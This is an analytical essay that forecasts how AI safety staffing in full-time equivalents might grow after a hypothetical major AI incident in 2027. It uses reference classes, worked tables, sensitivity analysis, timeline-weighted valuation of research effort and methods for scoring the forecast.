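1. State the quantity, the date and the condition. Nobody can check a forecast that AI safety "will grow a lot", but anyone with a staff count can check a forecast of full-time equivalents (FTEs) in September 2030 if a major incident happens in September 2027.
2. Forecast the baseline. For AI safety, this includes the growth since ChatGPT's release, because a future incident can't have caused it.
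3. Choose one or more *reference classes*, the sets of past cases from which to draw the forecast, and include events that led to no surge.
4. Take ranges for lag, peak ratio, half-life and plateau share from each class.
5. Give each class a weight according to how well it fits, then average the results.
6. Adjust for known differences between the new case and the old ones.

Every new case has features that seem to make it special. The forecast is worth recording both before and after adjusting for them, because checking later whether the adjustment helped requires both numbers.

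### Three reference classes

Alarm over an AI incident might bring in money and newcomers within a year or two, as it does after an outbreak, and most of the newcomers might leave once developers seemed to have fixed the fault. AI companies can often make a fault look fixed. People may also disagree about whether an incident is alarming or just a minor bug. A comment on *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025), an essay by the campaigner Holly Elmore, quotes the writer Gwern, who says that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". But effort might last longer than it did after SARS, which disappeared, because AI companies keep releasing more capable models. AI safety research has already grown for longer than research on most of the earlier outbreaks did.

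If AI incidents keep coming, terrorism research and biodefense are closer comparisons than oil spills. Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) quotes a comment by Stefan Schubert, who points out that people understand oil spills well and don't normally take one as a sign of many more to come. He expects people to react differently to harm from a poorly understood technology that becomes more powerful every year.

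However, people can get used to repeated events. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of armed robots. Drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response, and the press covers robotic assaults in Ukraine as defence-industry news. Effort can also fall while a threat continues, as it did when vaccine grants collapsed.

AI might instead belong with technologies whose own industry pays for safety work. AI companies already employ many safety researchers, and some of their work, such as getting a model to follow instructions, also improves the product. If the number of safety staff grows as fast as the companies do, baseline safety effort will rise quickly and a single incident may add little to it.

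This class has the least evidence, because none of the earlier series measures an industry's own safety staff. Olson wrote that AI companies' investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside their spending on more powerful systems. An incident that drove away customers could also shrink the budgets that pay for safety work. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts AI with aviation, which would otherwise be the obvious precedent. Crash investigators can usually find out what failed, whereas AI developers mostly retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without knowing what caused it.

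### Whether a warning shot would help

People in AI safety use *warning shot* to mean an event, often one that does limited harm, that leads society to prevent a much worse event. They disagree about whether to expect a useful response.

Barnett argued in November 2023 that many stories about AI risk wrongly assume an "inattentive humanity" that does little until it is too late. In the year after ChatGPT's release, while AI was still fairly harmless, leading scientists warned of extinction, Congress held a hearing, Britain hosted a safety summit and President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. Barnett expected regulation to become stricter as AI became more capable. He gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035. He worried more about hasty, badly designed rules than about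 a lack of rules.

Some of that early response did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and a commenter on Elmore's essay recalls a flurry of policymaking after ChatGPT, little of which lasted. But staff and funding kept growing.

Soares argued nearly the opposite a year before Barnett, in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). He saw COVID-19 as a practice run for AI. He reasoned that few scientists back gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and that it often depends on public money, so stopping it should be much easier than restraining a profitable industry. Yet he wrote that advocates had managed to do "approximately nothing" even after a pandemic that killed millions.

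Readers replied that governments had responded strongly to the September 11 attacks, the Year 2000 computer bug, the weapons left behind by the Soviet Union and the threat from asteroids. The asteroid example is weaker than it looks, because much of that money came with plans for human spaceflight. Another reader noted that campaigners often allow six to ten years for major legislation, so 2022 was too early to judge the response to COVID-19. Rob Bensinger defended Soares, arguing that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to perform better than they ever have.

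Barnett and Soares are partly predicting different things. Barnett expects a lot of attention and regulation, while Soares doubts that governments will do the particular things he thinks necessary. Soares could still be right even if the number of full-time-equivalent AI safety staff tripled after an incident, so a forecast of that number can settle only part of their disagreement.

Later work mostly concerns what has to be in place before an incident. The 2025 supplement notes that the United States responded to September 11 partly by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. It concludes that a small AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government were ready to propose one.

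Elmore makes a similar argument from her own experience. She left another field and founded the campaign group PauseAI US within months of first seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation. She says she acted that quickly because she had already thought about what such a machine would mean. She imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Hospitals would first blame power cuts or faulty software, and by the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest.

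*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* assesses possible incidents against several conditions, including whether people would blame AI and whether they would then turn against its development. An AI-assisted pandemic scores poorly on both. AI's role could be hard to establish, since scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a government fighting a new pandemic would probably want more AI to help it. A cyberattack would be easier to trace to AI, but the likely response is also more AI, for defence. The essay supports a halt to more powerful general AI, so its standard for success is much stricter than growth in safety staff.

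Which series an analyst should watch depends on where new money goes after a shock. After an AI-assisted pandemic, most of it might go to vaccines and protective equipment, which a count of AI safety staff would miss. An AI shock could also lead governments to spend more on speeding up AI development. *Warning Shots*, an essay from July 2026, describes how the Soviet satellite Sputnik set off a surge in American research funding in the late 1950s, which helped the United States catch up with a rival.

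Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a partial test. Lawfare called it a warning shot and argued that if the US government did not act on it, later jumps in capability might leave policymakers with only a choice between a crackdown and acceptance. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the government and industry put resources into restricting access while underfunding long-term protection against cyberattacks. If so, the response was quick but mostly limited who could use one model.

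Two other replies are more hopeful. *Warning shots* (2026) argues that no catastrophe is needed, because concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026 and job losses could create the political will to act. That is a reason to forecast a higher baseline of safety effort. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that preparation may have a large effect if the response to a warning shot could go well or badly.

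One example also suggests caution about confident forecasts. In a comment on Soares's essay from around October 2022, a reader cited a prediction market that put a 7 percent chance on a prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. ChatGPT came out soon afterwards, and within months many AI researchers had signed the extinction statement, so 7 percent looks too low, whatever the market's exact terms.

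### A worked forecast

The latest estimate of AI safety effort is 1,100 FTEs in September 2025. Suppose a major incident happens in September 2027. "Major" could mean that an official inquiry finds that an AI system helped cause at least 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth | 20% a year | Illustrative, half the rate from 2022 to 2025 |
| Onset lag | 6 months | Fast end of the range for nuclear regulators |
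| Peak lag | 3 years | Upper end of the median for staff |
| Peak ratio | 1.7 | Median for staff |
| Half-life of the fading part | 2 years | Illustrative, between coronavirus vaccine grants and Ebola research |
| Plateau share | 0 or 60% | Illustrative; the NRC kept 48% of its added staff for over 20 years |

The growth rate is the hardest number to choose. Donors are committing far more money than before, which suggests faster growth, but hiring may not keep up. Fellowship programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, but organisations were short of senior researchers to supervise them. Few fields grow by 40 percent a year for a decade, so 20 percent seems a reasonable middle value.

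At that rate, the baseline reaches 1,100 × 1.2⁵, or 2,737 FTEs, in September 2030. A peak ratio of 1.7 adds 0.7 × 2,737, or 1,916 FTEs. If the increase is steady between onset and peak, a fifth of those FTEs (383) will have been added one year after the incident.

The decline model described earlier gives the forecast after the peak. In the rise-and-fade pattern, half of the extra staff remain five years after the incident and 9 percent after ten. In the rise-and-plateau pattern, 80 percent remain after five years and 64 percent after ten. In the third pattern, little response, staffing follows the baseline.

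The next table gives an illustrative percentage chance of each pattern within each reference class. Papers visibly increased after four of five WHO emergency declarations, so the outbreak class has a 20 percent chance of little response. This is the closest available evidence to a base rate.

| Reference class | Weight | Rise and fade | Rise and plateau | Little response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 30% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
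| Continuing threat | 50% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Industry-funded safety | 20% | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Combined | 100% | 40% | 35% | 25% |

The continuing threat has the largest weight because new AI models have repeatedly renewed attention since 2022. The combined chance of rise and fade, for example, is 0.3 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 35, or 40 percent. Applying the combined chances to the three patterns gives the forecast, in FTEs:

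| Time after incident | Little response | Rise and fade | Rise and plateau | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,900 | 2,300 | 2,300 | 2,200 |
| 3 years | 2,700 | 4,700 | 4,700 | 4,200 |
| 5 years | 3,900 | 4,900 | 5,500 | 4,900 |
| 10 years | 9,800 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10,300 |

After three years, there is a 75 percent chance of roughly 4,700 and a 25 percent chance of roughly 2,700. The weighted average is 4,200, but none of the patterns predicts that figure, so a foundation planning how many grants it can check should prepare for both outcomes.

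On average, the incident adds about 1,400 FTEs after three years but only 500 after ten. By then the field has grown so much that even a lasting surge makes up a small part of it.

Two known differences might justify changing the peak ratio. The NRC and the offshore regulator needed money from Congress, whereas AI safety groups can hire with money that donors have already promised. Raising the ratio to 2 would increase the three-year forecast from 4,200 to 4,800. On the other hand, many of the people and donors most easily persuaded have already responded to ChatGPT and are part of the baseline. The record doesn't show which difference is larger, so the ratio stays at 1.7.

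The ratio also has to multiply the number of staff expected without an incident. The earlier staff ratios compare the peak with the level before the event. That makes little difference for Gulf inspectors, whose number had barely changed in decades. But 1.7 times the AI safety staff of 2027 would be about 2,700, no more than the field would reach by 2030 without an incident.

### Which input matters most

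The table changes one input at a time and gives the new weighted average for each value, in the same order.

| Input | Values tried | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth | 10% and 30% a year | 2,700 and 6,200 | 3,800 and 26,400 |
| Peak ratio | 1.2 and 3.4 | 3,100 and 7,700 | 9,900 and 11,500 |
| Peak lag | 1.5 and 5 years | 3,500 and 3,900 | 10,200 and 10,700 |
| Chance of little response | 50% and 10% | 3,700 and 4,500 | 10,100 and 10,400 |
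| Half-life | 1 and 10 years | No change | 10,200 and 10,800 |
| Plateau share | 30% and 90% | No change | 10,100 and 10,500 |

The peak ratio has the largest effect on the forecast after three years, but after ten years baseline growth has by far the largest. If the field kept growing by 40 percent a year, the baseline alone would pass 60,000 people in 2037, more than 20 times the NRC's current staff. Whether effort fades or lasts after a surge hardly affects the total, though much of the literature on past surges debates it.

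The choice of pattern matters more when estimating the effect of the incident itself. Of the 1,916 extra FTEs at the peak, 169 remain after ten years in one pattern and 1,217 in the other. A foundation that wants to know whether new donors will stay should forecast the extra FTEs rather than the total.

Extrapolating recent growth is risky even over a few years. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* cited an estimate that funding in the effective altruism movement, a major source of AI safety grants, grew 37 percent a year from 2015 to 2021. It named the FTX Foundation as an important funder shortly before FTX collapsed.

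### What a two-year lag costs

How much a delay matters depends on *AI timelines*, estimates of when AI will transform the world. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody should be confident of a narrow range. His median is 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent advocate of short timelines, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work, but his 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord kept the same median but could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

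In the rise-and-plateau pattern, the incident adds about 2,400 person-years of work within three years. If the same surge started two years later, it would add only about 100 by then, or 96 percent less. Over 15 years, the delay would reduce the extra work by 13 percent, from about 18,400 person-years to 16,000. A two-year lag is therefore a modest loss if timelines are long, but if they are short, the response can come too late to be much use.

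In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) explains why expected future effort should affect what people work on today. He suggests that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work. One more unit of work is then worth about 1/x, where x is all the work the problem will receive before it needs a solution. If AI comes soon, x will be small, so each person's contribution will be worth more.

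To compare AI arriving within 20 years (S, for soon) with AI arriving 20 to 70 years from now (L, for later), he used this formula:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here v is the value of extra work, p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work it will receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. The product of these estimates is 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought that scenario much less likely.

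That model assumes today's work does not attract more work later. A second model assumes it does, and the value of work then depends on how much each problem has already received. The result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and the individual estimates differed enough to reverse the conclusion.

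A forecast of effort gives an estimate of r. In the worked example, people do about 8,100 person-years of AI safety work between the incident and September 2030, and 52,400 by September 2037. Under the 1/x rule, an extra person-year would be worth about six times as much if AI transformed the world in 2030 as if it did so in 2037. Preparing for 2030 could be worthwhile even if 2037 were five times as likely. Including work from before 2027 would reduce the difference in value between the two cases.

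This argument is stronger if Barnett is right about society's response, because more people would then work on the problem later. But if Soares is right that later effort would be mostly misdirected, total useful effort would grow less, and useful work aimed at later scenarios would stay scarce.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) gave reasons to delay some kinds of work. He observed that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats, so research done decades ahead may address the wrong problem. He thought it plausible that specific research was then worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while building a movement or changing its direction could be worth ten times as much. But some research has to happen in sequence, so a late surge of staff can't make up for steps not taken in time.

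Ord recommended focusing on growth, skills and direction for about a decade, then more on research into specific risks. That decade has passed, but his newer essay still defends slow projects such as founding research fields and training students. A book with a one-in-five chance of coming out too late keeps 80 percent of its expected value, according to a summary posted under *Broad Timelines*. Ord also suspects that people who work on AI risk may already be betting too heavily on advanced AI arriving early, though he thinks governments should do more to prepare for that possibility.

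For a foundation expecting a surge, this suggests paying now for research that would be needed by 2030 and for training people who could supervise newcomers. Supervisors take years to train, so a foundation that waits until after an incident to fund their training can't add them quickly.

### Scoring the forecast

Before 2030, the forecaster should publish the definitions, the list of organisations and the counting method. Whoever checks the forecast should recount 2025 using the 2030 method, so that better counting isn't mistaken for a surge. If the new method gives 1,500 FTEs for 2025 instead of 1,100, the three-year forecast should rise in proportion, from 4,200 to about 5,700.

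For a growing field, ratios are a fairer measure of forecast error than differences. The absolute value of ln(forecast / actual) is the same for a forecast that is twice the actual number as for one that is half of it. If the forecast is 4,200 and the actual count is 3,000, the error is 0.34.

The forecast gives a 75 percent chance of a clear response, which could be defined as a 2030 count at least 30 percent above the baseline. This probability can be scored separately with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecast would score 0.06 if there was a clear response and 0.56 if there was not, while a forecast of 50 percent would score 0.25 in either case.

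The forecaster should re-estimate the baseline from counts made just before the incident. If the field's baseline growth is 30 percent a year, it would reach 4,100 FTEs by 2030 without any response to the incident, and someone using the original baseline would mistake that growth for a surge.

Telling a fade from a plateau will be much harder, because five years after the incident the two patterns differ by about 12 percent, much less than the possible error in the existing staff count. Following a fixed group of organisations, or counting people who joined after the incident and stayed, would be a better test.

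If no major incident happens in 2027, only the baseline forecast can be scored, because the other forecast predicts the response to an incident. Barnett's prediction about deception rules is simpler to check because he wrote a prediction-market question with specific conditions. However, he gave a range of 60 to 90 percent, so his score depends on which probability is used. If the United States adopts no such rules before 2035, his Brier score would be 0.36 at 60 percent and 0.81 at 90 percent.

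One result is weak evidence about the method, since an event with a 75 percent chance fails to happen one time in four. Applying the same procedure to other hazards would help. The Ebola emergency of 2026 is a convenient test because Ebola papers and grants from the next two years will be available well before anyone can count AI safety staff in 2030.
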